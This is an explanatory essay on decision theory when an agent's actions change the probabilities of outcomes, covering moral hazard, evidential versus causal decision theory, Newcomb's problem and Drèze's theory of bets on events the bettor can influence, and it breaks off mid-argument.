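# Maximising expected value when actions change the probabilities of outcomes

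## What changes when an action affects the odds

In decision theory, the expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to pick the action with the highest expected value. Textbook examples usually involve uncertainty about something the agent can't affect, such as the weather or the traffic. In many real decisions, however, the agent's actions change the probabilities. A basketball player can't guarantee that a shot will go in, and a candidate can't guarantee winning an election, but both can make success more likely. The rule of maximising expected value still applies, but in choosing an action the agent now also chooses the probabilities. Economists study such cases under the name "moral hazard", and operations researchers call them "decision-dependent" or "endogenous" uncertainty.

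### Two problems and two formulas

An *action* is something the agent can be sure of doing if it chooses to, such as aiming at a point. An *outcome* is a result that matters to the agent, such as hitting the target, winning or getting soaked. A *state* is a full description of the uncertain facts that an action's outcome depends on. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. *Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) uses "options" and "consequences" where others use "acts" and "outcomes", but both sets of terms describe the same table, with a row for each action, a column for each state and an outcome in each cell.

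The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a table of utilities for a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Taking the umbrella wins, 5 against 4. Written generally, with p(s) for the probability of state s and u(a, s) for the utility of what action a leads to in that state, the calculation is

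V(a) = Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s).

The walker has no say over p(s). Rain is as likely with the umbrella as without it.

Decisions depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. In a variant from the same encyclopedia article, the walker still likes being dry and unencumbered best and being wet least, but the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the recommendation changes from taking it to leaving it, even though the order of preference is the same. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any decision.

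Now take a free throw in basketball, an unopposed shot from a marked line. Suppose a player scores 60% of the time with one technique and 70% with another. The uncertain thing is whether the ball goes in, and its probability depends on the technique. So the formula needs a probability that varies with the action, p(o|a), the probability of outcome o if the agent does a:

V(a) = Σₒ p(o|a) · u(a, o).

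With a utility of 1 for a score and 0 for a miss, the techniques come to 0.6 and 0.7.

The a inside u(a, o) leaves room for a player who finds one technique tiring or undignified. Often it can go. An agent has *outcome-based preferences* if it cares only about which outcome occurs and not about the action that led to it, and then u(a, o) is just u(o). Suppose that the player has such preferences, and suppose also (wrongly) that the chance of scoring is the same whatever the technique. The formula shrinks to

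V(a) = Σₒ p(o) · u(o),

and the action has vanished from the right-hand side. Every technique has the same value and there is nothing left to decide. All the worth of an action must therefore come from the probabilities it shifts. With two outcomes the difference between techniques a and b is

V(b) − V(a) = [p(score|b) − p(score|a)] · [u(score) − u(miss)],

which here is 0.10 × 1.

This collapse doesn't happen with the umbrella, because carrying one changes how rain affects the walker. By contrast, a given score is worth the same whichever throwing technique the player uses.

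The two formulas are compatible. The encyclopedia article connects them using a method that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage: to find p(o|a), add up the probabilities of all the states in which a leads to o. Leaving the umbrella then gives a 0.6 chance of being wet and a 0.4 chance of being dry and unencumbered, and the total is again 4. Taking the umbrella therefore changes the odds of an outcome too, since it lowers the chance of a soaking from 0.6 to 0. The two examples differ in what can serve as a state. The walker can use rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect its probability. For the free throw, the obvious states are "score" and "miss", but the technique changes their probabilities. Savage's theory requires states that no action affects, so the thrower's states would have to be much finer facts, about muscles, air and ball, that determine whether each technique would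 succeed.

### Actions as a choice of odds, at a price

The player may also care about the technique itself, if only because the better one takes work. Sinander (2023), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, analyses the standard economic model of this. An agent chooses a level of effort e, which has a cost C(e) and determines the probability distribution over outcomes. The value of an effort level is the expected utility under its distribution minus its cost. If the 70% technique has a cost of 0.04 in utility and the 60% technique has none, the better technique still has the higher value, 0.66 against 0.60. It stops being worthwhile once its cost exceeds 0.10, the gain in expected utility.

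In this model, effort matters only through its cost and the distribution it produces. Sinander proves that the model can therefore omit effort and let the agent choose the distribution p directly, at a cost c(p) equal to the lowest cost of producing p. Distributions the agent cannot produce have infinite cost. The agent may also randomise. A player who tosses a coin to pick the technique scores 65% of the time at an average cost of 0.02, and by varying the odds of picking each technique, the player can reach any scoring rate from 60% to 70%.

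In the umbrella problem, the walker takes the probabilities of the weather as given and chooses whether to carry an umbrella, whereas the player chooses between actions that give the outcomes different probabilities.

### Attempts and results

Maximising expected value works only if every action on the list is something the agent can be sure of doing, such as aiming at a target rather than hitting it. Suppose an archer can shoot at a small target worth 10 or a large one worth 3, and hits the small one 10% of the time and the large one 80% of the time. If the actions are "aim at the small target" and "aim at the large target", their expected values are 1 and 2.4, so the large target is the better choice. If the actions are "hit the small target" and "hit the large target", each succeeds by definition, so their values are 10 and 3, and the calculation favours the small target because it leaves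 out the archer's accuracy.

In *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, the philosopher John Pollock (2002) turns this into a general objection. He argues that the usual rule is defensible only if the agent can perform the actions infallibly, an assumption he calls action omnipotence. In his example, someone is choosing between going to a movie and staying home with a book. The only way to the cinema is by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. That chance matters to the decision, but the expected value of *going to the movie* averages over what happens if the person does go, so it ignores the chance of being stuck at home.

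Decision analysts deal with this by moving the uncertainty from the action to its results, so the choice is between *trying* to go and staying in. Pollock tests this approach with a bet that pays $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes' time or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed now but may recover by then. If the options are the wiggles themselves, the right finger is worth $100 and is always the better option. If they are attempts, trying the right finger is worth $100 times the chance of success, which makes it better only when that chance exceeds one in ten.

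Multiplying the value of a successful action by its probability of success leaves out what happens when the action fails. Someone who leans on a pry bar and fails to shift a boulder has still used energy and may have pulled a muscle. These effects come from the attempt itself, so failure must be included as an outcome with its own utility, as it is in the formula with p(o|a).

One might evaluate decisions instead of attempts. Pollock rejects that because a decision can have effects irrelevant to the merits of the act. For example, a man's decision to run for Congress might anger his wife even if she would come round once the campaign began. Pollock also denies that trying is always within our power. If you have watched someone throw a wooden block into an incinerator and believe it has burnt, nothing you could do would count as trying to paint it red. Similarly, a player in a war game may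 plan an attack with an aeroplane that the opponent destroys first.

Pollock's own proposal is to multiply the gain from trying an action by the probability of being able to try it. The gain is measured against doing none of the alternatives when one could have tried the action. Using the total instead of the gain can rank actions wrongly. Suppose you receive $10 whatever happens. Action A would add $10, but you have only an even chance of being able to attempt it, while action B would add $1 for certain. Discounting the totals gives $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly favours B, whereas discounting the gains gives $5 for A and $1 for B. Pollock shows that his proposal amounts to ranking conditional policies of the form "try A if you can".

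The possibility that an agent will be unable to carry out its chosen action matters more when there is a longer delay between choosing and acting. A player already at the line with the ball in hand has a negligible chance of being unable to attempt the shot, so treating the attempt as certain introduces no significant error. The same assumption may cause a large error for a plan to be carried out next month. Assuming that an agent can be sure of its action is an idealisation, but a much milder one than assuming that it can be sure of the result.

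### Influence and control

Agents differ in how far they can move a probability. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) illustrates this with a manager. She has *control* over her own employee's promotion, because she decides on it and can give it any probability from 0 to 1. A colleague decides on another employee's promotion, and she has *influence* over it, because her recommendations can move its probability within a narrower range, anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. She has neither control nor influence over promotions handled by a manager she has never met. Baccelli takes the distinction from Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini. Their earlier working paper, *Moral Hazard and Conditional Preferences* (1995), treated a theory in which agents choose which event will occur as a special case of decision theory with moral hazard.

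The free-throw shooter can lower the probability of scoring to 0 by missing on purpose, but no technique raises it above 0.7. In most sports, players can likewise guarantee failure but not success.

*Espérance morale avec risque moral* ("Moral expectation with moral hazard"; Drèze 1987) gives the example of an archer with a real chance at an Olympic event who is indifferent between staking $100 on his winning, on his losing and on the toss of a coin. He might not be indifferent with $100,000 at stake, because a prize that large for losing might lead him to miss on purpose. Drèze counts among such situations what John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, called games of strength and skill, in which the players' physical performance helps to decide the result. People can also influence events outside sport. Drèze allows bets on any event that an outsider can verify,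 and mentions running a mile in seven minutes and surviving for a given period.

An agent chooses according to the influence it believes it has, and Sinander distinguishes two ways its beliefs can be wrong. An overconfident agent overestimates its power to change the distribution of outcomes. An optimistic agent expects a better distribution than is realistic. Take the player whose true probabilities are 60% and 70%, and suppose the better technique now costs 0.15, more than the 0.10 it gains. A player who believes the probabilities are 70% and 80% is too optimistic about both techniques but correctly rejects the better one, because he is right about the difference between them. A player who believes they are 60% and 80% expects a gain of 0.20 and wrongly chooses the better technique.

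### Where probability and utility become entangled

The walker can take the chance of rain from a forecast without considering how unpleasant it is to be wet. When agents can change the odds, probability and utility are harder to separate, both for the agents and for anyone trying to understand them. How much an agent gains by shifting a probability depends on the difference in utility between the outcomes, so ten percentage points on a free throw matter ten times as much when the gap in utility between scoring and missing is ten times as wide. The prizes also affect what the agent does, and therefore the probabilities, as with the archer who will be paid if he loses. And an observer may be able to infer only the products of probability and utility from an agent's choices between bets. As Baccelli points out for the ordinary expected-utility model, an event that is half as likely but whose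 prizes are worth twice as much to the agent contributes the same amount to the total.

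## Why reasoning with fixed states can recommend the wrong action

For the free-throw shooter, the obvious states were "score" and "miss", and the technique changed the probability of both. Someone who treats such states as fixed can choose the worse action. For example, an athlete with a match tomorrow can spend today training or resting. She wants to win, but she also prefers being rested to being tired, and her utilities are as follows.

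| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 8 | 0 |
| Rest | 10 | 2 |

She might reason that she will either win or lose. If she is going to win, resting is worth 10 and training 8. If she is going to lose, resting is worth 2 and training 0. Resting is better by 2 either way, so she should rest. One action *dominates* another when it has higher utility in every state, and under the dominance principle, agents should prefer the dominant action. The argument is attractive because it seems to require no probabilities.

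Suppose, however, that she wins with probability 0.7 if she trains and 0.3 if she rests. Then

V(train) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6

V(rest) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4,

and training is better by 1.2.

Her comparison within each column is correct. The mistake comes when she combines the columns, because that step assumes that each column has the same probability in both rows. If her chance of winning were p whatever she did, resting would come out ahead by exactly 2 for every value of p. Once the chance depends on the action, the difference is

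V(train) − V(rest) = 8 × [p(win|train) − p(win|rest)] − 2.

A win is worth 8 more than a loss whether or not she has trained, and the tiredness from training lowers the value of either result by 2. Training therefore has the higher expected value if it raises her chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, and here it raises it by 40.

She can't fix the argument by using her best single estimate of winning in both rows. If she is sure she will train, that estimate is 0.7, which gives resting a value of 7.6. But 7.6 is the value of resting while keeping the chance of winning that comes from training, which isn't one of her options.

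The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example is a nation deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons when it knows that its rival will follow. In Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, war has a utility of −100 with the weapons and −50 without them, and peace has a utility of 0 with them and 50 without. Disarming is therefore better by 50 whether or not war occurs. But someone who believes in deterrence may put the chance of war at 0.1 with the weapons and 0.8 without, which gives arming an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. On these utilities, arming is better only if it cuts the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points, so someone who thinks that the weapons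 deter war, but by less than that, should still disarm.

### Savage's requirement and Jeffrey's formula

Savage requires that no action affect the states, so "win" and "lose" cannot be states. They are also too coarse to be states in his sense, because even if we know that the athlete trained and won, we may not know what would have happened if she had rested.

Later writers have repeated the requirement. The philosopher James Joyce wrote in 1999 that Savage's framework makes sense only if the probabilities of the states don't depend on the choice of action, and the economist Peter Wakker's 2010 textbook excludes events that the decision-maker can influence. Baccelli, who quotes both, thinks the requirement is too sweeping, because an observer can still use Savage's framework to describe the bets of some agents who can influence events.

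Jeffrey's alternative was to keep the convenient states and change the weights:

V(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) · u(a, s), where p(s|a) = p(s and a) / p(a).

The formula now weights each state by its probability conditional on the action, which is how the athlete arrived at 5.6 and 4.4. If the states are independent of the action, p(s|a) equals p(s), so the formula reduces to Savage's and dominance reasoning is safe again. Jeffrey pointed out that people often frame their decisions using states that depend on what they do, and he worried that they might not be able to find independent ones. In her survey *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers his solution more elegant than Savage's because it doesn't restrict decision problems to those with independent states.

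Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer however the agent divides up the possibilities, an advantage philosophers call partition invariance. With fixed probabilities, the answer can depend on the division. The philosopher David Lewis noticed an extreme case. Suppose the athlete's states are "I end up with 10", "I end up with 8", "I end up with 2" and "I end up with 0". Within each state, both actions have the same utility by definition, so with fixed probabilities training and resting always tie, regardless of how training affects her chances.

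The formula requires the agent to assign a probability to her own action, since p(a) is in the denominator. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that people can't hold such probabilities while they are still deliberating. Joyce replied that they can, but that nobody can measure these probabilities in the usual way, by offering bets. A bet on whether the athlete will train gives her a reason to train or not to train, so offering it can change the probability it is meant to measure.

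### When training is only a symptom

A conditional probability measures how strongly one thing is evidence for another, but the first can be evidence for the second without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the next.

Now imagine 200 athletes, 100 of them fit and 100 unfit. The fit ones win 90% of their matches and the unfit ones 10%, and a day's training makes no difference to either group. But fit athletes feel more like training, so 75 of them train, compared with 25 of the unfit. If each athlete plays one match, the 100 who train can expect 70 wins between them (67.5 from the fit and 2.5 from the unfit), and the 100 who rest can expect 30.

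The conditional probabilities are therefore 0.7 and 0.3, as before, and Jeffrey's formula again gives 5.6 for training and 4.4 for resting. But training achieves nothing here. Training is worth 7.2 and resting 9.2 for a fit athlete, compared with 0.8 and 2.8 for an unfit one. An athlete who thinks herself equally likely to be fit or unfit should therefore value training at 4 and resting at 6. Resting is better by 2, so the dominance argument is right in this case.

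In many real cases, training helps somewhat and fitter people also train more. The 25-point threshold still applies, but only the part of the gap that training causes counts towards it. If training causes 30 of the 40 points, she should train, and if it causes 20, she should rest. She can't work out the split from records of who trained and who won alone, so she needs to use causal estimation.

Titelbaum gives an example with the same structure, in which a drinker is considering a third appletini but doesn't want to become a smoker. People with addictive personalities are more likely to have a third drink and more likely to become smokers. If his personality is already settled, refusing the drink does nothing to prevent him from becoming a smoker. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called such a refusal "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms".

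### The causal formulas

Causal decision theorists weight results by what the action would bring about. Robert Stalnaker suggested how to do this in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the suggestion and made it public. Their formula uses the probability of a conditional statement:

U(a) = Σₒ p(a □→ o) · u(a, o),

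where a □→ o means "if the agent did a, o would result". Gibbard and Harper contrasted this quantity with the one that uses conditional probabilities, which measures how welcome the *news* of the action would be. News that an athlete has trained is good news in the example with the 200, because it suggests that she is fit.

Skyrms got a similar result without such conditionals. He separated the factors K that the agent can't influence from the things that she can:

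U(a) = Σ_K p(K) · Σₒ p(o|K, a) · u(a, o).

This calculation gave 4 and 6, with "fit" and "unfit" as the two values of K. The agent works out the action's value for each K, then averages those values using probabilities of K that don't vary with the action. Lewis averaged over "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Joyce's version starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. To evaluate training, the athlete moves her probability for each world in which she rests to the nearby worlds in which she trains, using causal relations to decide which worlds are nearby.

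Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that these formulas agree under fairly mild conditions and differ mainly in how much they require to be settled about untried actions. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome an action would have had. Lewis and Skyrms assume only that there is a fact about what the chances would have been. Joyce requires neither. The differences matter in cases like a coin toss. Suppose a $100 ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both untrue and have probability zero. The Gibbard–Harper formula then gives buying the ticket a value of zero, the same as refusing it, even though buying it loses at least $99. Formulas that use chances avoid this problem.

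The formulas with conditionals also need the right reading of "if". "If she were training today, she would be a fit athlete" is true in one sense, because it reasons backwards from the training to its likely cause. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper critical of the causal view, gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. It is true in the same sense that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper accepts, though, that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a reading that excludes such backtracking.

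### Newcomb's problem and the evidential reply

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and utility is proportional to money, then with conditional probabilities taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. But your choice can't change what is already in the box, so on the causal formulas taking both is worth $1,000 more, however likely you think the million is to be there. Defenders of taking one box reply that people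 who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, if you could.

Some evidential theorists think that Jeffrey's formula, properly applied, already gives the causal answer. In an argument known as the tickle defence, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that agents know their own beliefs and desires, so the act itself gives them no further evidence. Suppose that among the 200 athletes fitness affects training only through a felt wish to train, and that everyone acts on the wish. An athlete who notices the wish in herself can already infer a 0.75 chance of being fit and a 0.7 chance of winning. Training would give her no further evidence. With 0.7 in both rows, training is worth 5.6 and resting 7.6, so Jeffrey's formula now recommends resting. If she notices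 that she has no such wish, the values are 2.4 and 4.4, and the formula still recommends resting.

This defence works for athletes who know themselves well. Lewis and Pollock objected that decision theory should also guide people who don't know their own beliefs and desires, or who don't act on them. In Newcomb's problem, the defence can fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent does. Jordan Howard Sobel, another causal theorist, held that even when the evidential formula gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reason.

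The causal approach also has difficulties. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that an agent's degrees of belief in conditionals about her own acts collapse into the evidential probabilities once we account for how she would update on performing the act. Fusco derives this from assumptions that both classical causal theorists and their critics accept, so the contrast between the two formulas may be less secure than the examples suggest.

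If the athlete has worked out what a day's training does for her, the evidential and causal probabilities are the same, so she makes the same decision with either. They differ when she estimates them from records of other people, who chose for their own reasons, and then there is a strong case for using the causal ones. If training doesn't itself improve her chance of winning, training to resemble the people who win will only tire her. So p(o|a) in the formula for actions that change the odds should mean the probability that o would result if the agent did a.

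### Rebuilding the states

We can also keep Savage's formula by choosing states that the actions don't affect. The states can't be "win" and "lose", but they can be the four possible ways the result of the match could depend on what the athlete does today.

| | Win either way | Win only if trained | Win only if rested | Lose either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

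Each state is a function that assigns an outcome to every action. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, attributes this construction to Jeffrey by way of Gibbard and Harper, and shows that any single-person decision under uncertainty fits it. Training doesn't change which state holds. If the athlete would win this match only if trained, that remains true when she rests, and she loses.

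Dominance reasoning is valid in this table, but it no longer favours resting, because training is better by 6 in the second column. The athlete has to use probabilities. If training wins 70% of the time, the two states in which she wins after training must have probabilities that add up to 0.7. Likewise, "win either way" and "win only if rested" must add up to 0.3. In the order of the columns, (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.3) satisfies both conditions, and so does (0.21, 0.49, 0.09, 0.21). Under either distribution training is worth 5.6. For resting, they give

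0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.4

0.21 × 10 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.21 × 2 = 4.4.

The distributions differ in how often training makes her lose a match she would have won rested. With (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.3), this never happens. With (0.21, 0.49, 0.09, 0.21), it happens 9% of the time, and the result after training is statistically independent of what the result after resting would have been. More generally, "win only if rested" can have any probability t from 0 to 0.3, which makes the whole distribution (0.3 − t, 0.4 + t, t, 0.3 − t). The value of t does not affect the expected utilities because the value of each action depends only on how often that action wins.

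The rebuilt states also work when training is only a symptom and makes no difference to any match. The only states with positive probability are then "win either way" and "lose either way". Resting is better by 2 in both, and with a probability of 0.5 on each, the expected values are again 4 for training and 6 for resting. But "win either way" is true for 70% of people who train and only 30% of people who rest, so the states are correlated with the action even though they are causally independent of it. To get the right answer from Savage's formula, the athlete must ignore this correlation and use the overall probability of 0.5, which makes the repaired theory a causal one. Gallow points out that if every action has a definite outcome in every state, Lewis's dependency hypotheses can be these functions from actions to outcomes, and Lewis's formula then gives the same values as Gibbard and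 Harper's.

### What the rebuilt states gain and cost

The main advantage of the four-column table is that it shows the causal assumptions. An athlete who treats "win" and "lose" as the states can use dominance reasoning without noticing. With the four columns, she has to consider whether training would turn some losses into wins.

The construction also adapts to new information, which is why Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, recommends building states from actions and outcomes. If the athlete discovers a third option, such as light training, each of her four states splits in two, according to whether she would win after light training. If she learns that the match can end in a draw, the original two actions give nine states instead of four.

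Karni applies the method to Savage's example of a cook deciding whether to break a possibly rotten egg into a bowl with five good ones, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage used two states, "good" and "rotten". Karni's method gives four, because inspecting the egg in the bowl and inspecting it in the saucer could lead to opposite verdicts. If the cook thinks neither inspection can go wrong, the two extra states have probability zero and only Savage's two remain. Savage made that judgement for the cook by using only two states.

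One problem is that nobody can observe which state was true. An athlete who trains and wins knows that the state was "win either way" or "win only if trained", but she can't replay the match after a day's rest to find out which. Karni gives the example of a patient who has surgery at one hospital and can never learn how the same surgery would have gone at another. More data doesn't help, because a thousand matches after training and a thousand after resting would let us estimate the 0.7 and the 0.3 more precisely but still leave t anywhere from 0 to 0.3.

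This ignorance matters only to people who care about what would have happened as well as what actually happens. Suppose that, for the athlete, losing a match she would have won by resting is 20 units worse than an ordinary loss. If training never makes her lose a match she would otherwise have won, it is still worth 5.6 and she should train. If it does so 9% of the time, its value falls by 1.8, to 3.8, which is below the 4.4 for resting. Her match records could be identical in both cases.

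Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, study preferences of this kind, which can represent regret or a principle of doing no harm. They describe a judge who can release people before trial or impose cash bail. Five-sixths of people would avoid rearrest if released, and six-sevenths would avoid it on bail. If each person's results under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who gives a prevented rearrest half the weight of a caused one will choose release, even though bail has the lower rearrest rate. If instead bail never causes a rearrest, it prevents one in 1/42 of cases, and the same judge should impose it, although the overall rates are unchanged. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which critics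 had denied, provided that the preferences range over all the potential outcomes and not just the realised one. They accept that the expected values generally cannot be determined from data unless the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome.

Another drawback is the number of states. With m outcomes and n actions there are mⁿ states, one for each function from actions to outcomes. Ten actions and two outcomes need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and adding a draw as a third outcome raises that to 59,049. A player choosing where to aim on a continuous target would need infinitely many. For ten actions and two outcomes, the formula with p(o|a) needs only ten probabilities, one chance of winning for each action.

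Using these functions also assumes that there is a fact about how each untried action would have turned out. Someone who doubts this, as Lewis did, can let the states specify chances instead. The athlete's problem might then have a single state, "a 0.7 chance of winning if trained and 0.3 if rested". But with only one state, Savage's formula has nothing to average over, so the outcomes have to be weighted by p(o|a) instead.

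The repair causes trouble for Savage's derivation of an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among *acts*, which for him include every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If the outcomes are just "win" and "lose", the athlete's four states allow 16 such assignments. Schipper shows, in an example with the same structure, that only four of the 16 are coherent. Two are training and resting. The other two are doing whichever would win and doing whichever would lose, in the states where the choice matters. The remaining 12 require her to win in "lose either way", lose in "win either way", or both. They include the constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage's derivation depends on constant acts, and Schipper notes that they are important for identifying attitudes to risk.

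Schipper considers three solutions and finds each unsatisfactory. A theorist can discard every state in which some outcome is unavailable, but for the athlete that means ignoring "win either way" and "lose either way", which have a combined probability of 0.6 in the distribution where training never turns a win into a loss. Keeping all the states but allowing only the coherent acts leaves too few choices to reveal her beliefs. For example, she wins in "win either way" whichever coherent act she chooses, so choices between acts that differ only in whether she wins cannot show how likely she thinks that state is. The theorist can instead ask her to rank the incoherent acts as well, but then she must say how much she would like a bet that pays her for winning a match she would lose whatever she did.

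## The value of a bet on an event the agent can influence

The athlete's rebuilt states require her to rank bets on facts that nobody can observe. Drèze avoided this by keeping "win" and "lose" as the events, which anyone can check. He attached prizes to them and worked out what such a bet is worth to someone who can affect which event occurs. The theory dates from his 1958 doctoral thesis and a 1961 article, and he published fuller versions in the 1980s. By then economists routinely used the same formula in applied work, and Drèze was surprised that they never justified it.

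### The archer and the size of the prize

We can measure someone's probability for an event by offering them bets. If a person is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains tomorrow and winning $100 if a fair coin lands heads, their probability of rain is one half. This method works only if the answer doesn't depend on the prize, as Savage's axioms require.

Inferring an agent's probability from his bets can fail when he can influence the event. Drèze gives the example of an Olympic archer who, with $100 at stake, is indifferent between betting on his winning, on his losing and on a coin toss. This suggests that his probability of winning is one half. But if the stake rises to $100,000, he may prefer to bet on losing, because he can miss on purpose.

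An archer who also values winning for its own sake would behave like this. Suppose he wins half the time when he tries, can lose whenever he likes, and values an Olympic win at $1,000. Suppose also that his utility is linear in money, so we can measure it in dollars. The most he can expect from each bet is as follows.

| Prize | On winning | On losing | On heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 550 | 550 | 550 |
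| $100,000 | 50,500 | 100,000 | 50,500 |

Suppose an archer has a 50% chance of winning if he tries, and winning pays $1,000. If losing pays $100, trying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550 and missing on purpose gives $100, so he tries. If losing pays $100,000, trying has an expected value of $50,500 and missing on purpose gives $100,000. He starts to miss on purpose once the prize for losing exceeds $1,000. An observer who offered only the larger prize would correctly conclude that the archer expects to lose, but he expects to lose only because of the bet.

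Drèze treats the value of winning for its own sake as a separate complication, called state-dependent utility. His basic theorem is about an archer who cares only about the prize, and so would miss on purpose even for $100.

### When to toss the coin

Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified Savage's theory in 1963 by adding gambling devices with known odds, such as coins and roulette wheels. Suppose the archer learns that a coin toss will decide whether he gets $100,000 for winning or for losing. According to their "reversal of order" axiom, he shouldn't care whether the toss comes before or after the contest.

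The axiom is plausible for bets on the weather. If a coin toss decides whether a prize is awarded for rain or for sunshine, the chance of getting the prize is one half either way, and hearing the result early doesn't help. An archer can use the early result, because he can miss on purpose if the prize is awarded for losing. Drèze therefore infers that an archer who insists on tossing first intends to aim according to the result. In *Nested Identification of Subjective Probabilities*, Drèze (2005) gives record-breaking performances in athletics as another case in which the axiom fails.

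He also has an example from taxation. Tax authorities that audit a sample of returns draw the sample after people have filed. If they drew it beforehand and told everyone, the people chosen could prepare detailed evidence and the rest could save themselves the trouble. (The rest could also cheat, which is a good reason not to tell them.)

### The attainable set

Drèze's rule values a bet at the highest expected utility that the agent can get from it by changing the odds:

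V(f) = max over p in P of Σₑ p(e) · u(f(e)).

Here f(e) is the prize that bet f gives in event e, and u is the utility of a prize. P is the *attainable set*, which contains every probability distribution over the events that the agent can bring about. If P contains only one distribution, the agent has no influence and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. The only role of actions is to explain why P has more than one member. They don't appear in the formula, because Drèze assumes that an observer sees which bets the agent prefers but not which actions the agent takes.

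Now take an archer who cares only about money and can give himself any probability of winning from 0 to 0.5. A bet that pays w for winning and l for losing is worth

V(w, l) = max over p from 0 to 0.5 of [p · w + (1 − p) · l].

The expression in brackets is linear in p, so the best p is at one end of the range: 0.5 if winning pays more and 0 if losing pays more. A bet that pays $100 if the agent wins is therefore worth $50, while a bet that pays $100 if the agent loses is worth $100.

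Suppose that a coin toss decides which of the two events pays the $100. If the toss comes before the shot, the archer is equally likely to hold the bet worth $50 or the one worth $100, so his expected prize is $75. If the toss comes after the shot, he has to choose p without knowing which event pays. Whichever event occurs, he then has an even chance of the $100, so his expected prize is $50 whatever p he chooses. Learning the result before he shoots is therefore worth $25 to him. The gain comes entirely from the half of cases in which the coin picks losing, when missing on purpose raises his expected prize from $50 to $100.

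In Drèze's theorem the set P is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Drèze interprets this as the ability to randomise, as the free-throw shooter does when he tosses a coin to pick a technique. P is also closed, meaning it includes its boundary. The archer can therefore reach 0.5, not just get arbitrarily close to it, so there is always a best choice.

### Two weaker axioms about timing

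To justify the formula, Drèze keeps most of the usual assumptions. The agent's preferences among lotteries over bets satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a lottery that the agent settles immediately is worth the average value of the bets it might produce. The agent's ranking of prizes doesn't reverse from one event to another, and the agent isn't indifferent between all options. Drèze replaces reversal of order with two weaker axioms.

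According to the first, the agent never strictly prefers the toss to come later, because an archer who hears the result early can still shoot exactly as he would have without it.

The second axiom concerns constant bets, which pay the same in every event. If a toss decides between a constant bet and any other bet, its timing makes no difference. Suppose a coin toss gives the archer either a bet that pays $100 if he wins or a sure $40. If the toss comes before he shoots, the prospect is worth half of the bet's $50 value plus half of $40, which is $45. If the toss comes after he shoots, he can shoot as though he held the bet. The prospect is still worth $45, because how he shoots doesn't matter if he gets the $40.

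Timing can also be irrelevant when neither bet is constant. An archer who will get either $100 or $60 for winning should try to win in both cases, so he gains nothing by knowing which amount it is before he shoots. Drèze calls such pairs of bets "equipotent", a word Savage suggested to him. Two bets can each be equipotent with a third but not with each other. The sure $40 is equipotent with $100 for winning and with $100 for losing, but the archer should try to win if he has the first of those bets and try to lose if he has the second.

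### From the axioms to the set

The proof turns these statements about timing into statements about the shape of V. Let v be the list of expected utilities that a bet gives in each event, on a scale where the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Drèze first shows that the value of a bet depends only on this list, so we can write it as V(v). Suppose a random device picks the bet with list v with probability α and otherwise picks the bet with list w. If the agent learns the result early, the prospect is worth the average of the two values. If the agent learns it late, the prospect is a single bet whose utilities are averages. The axiom that early information never hurts therefore says that

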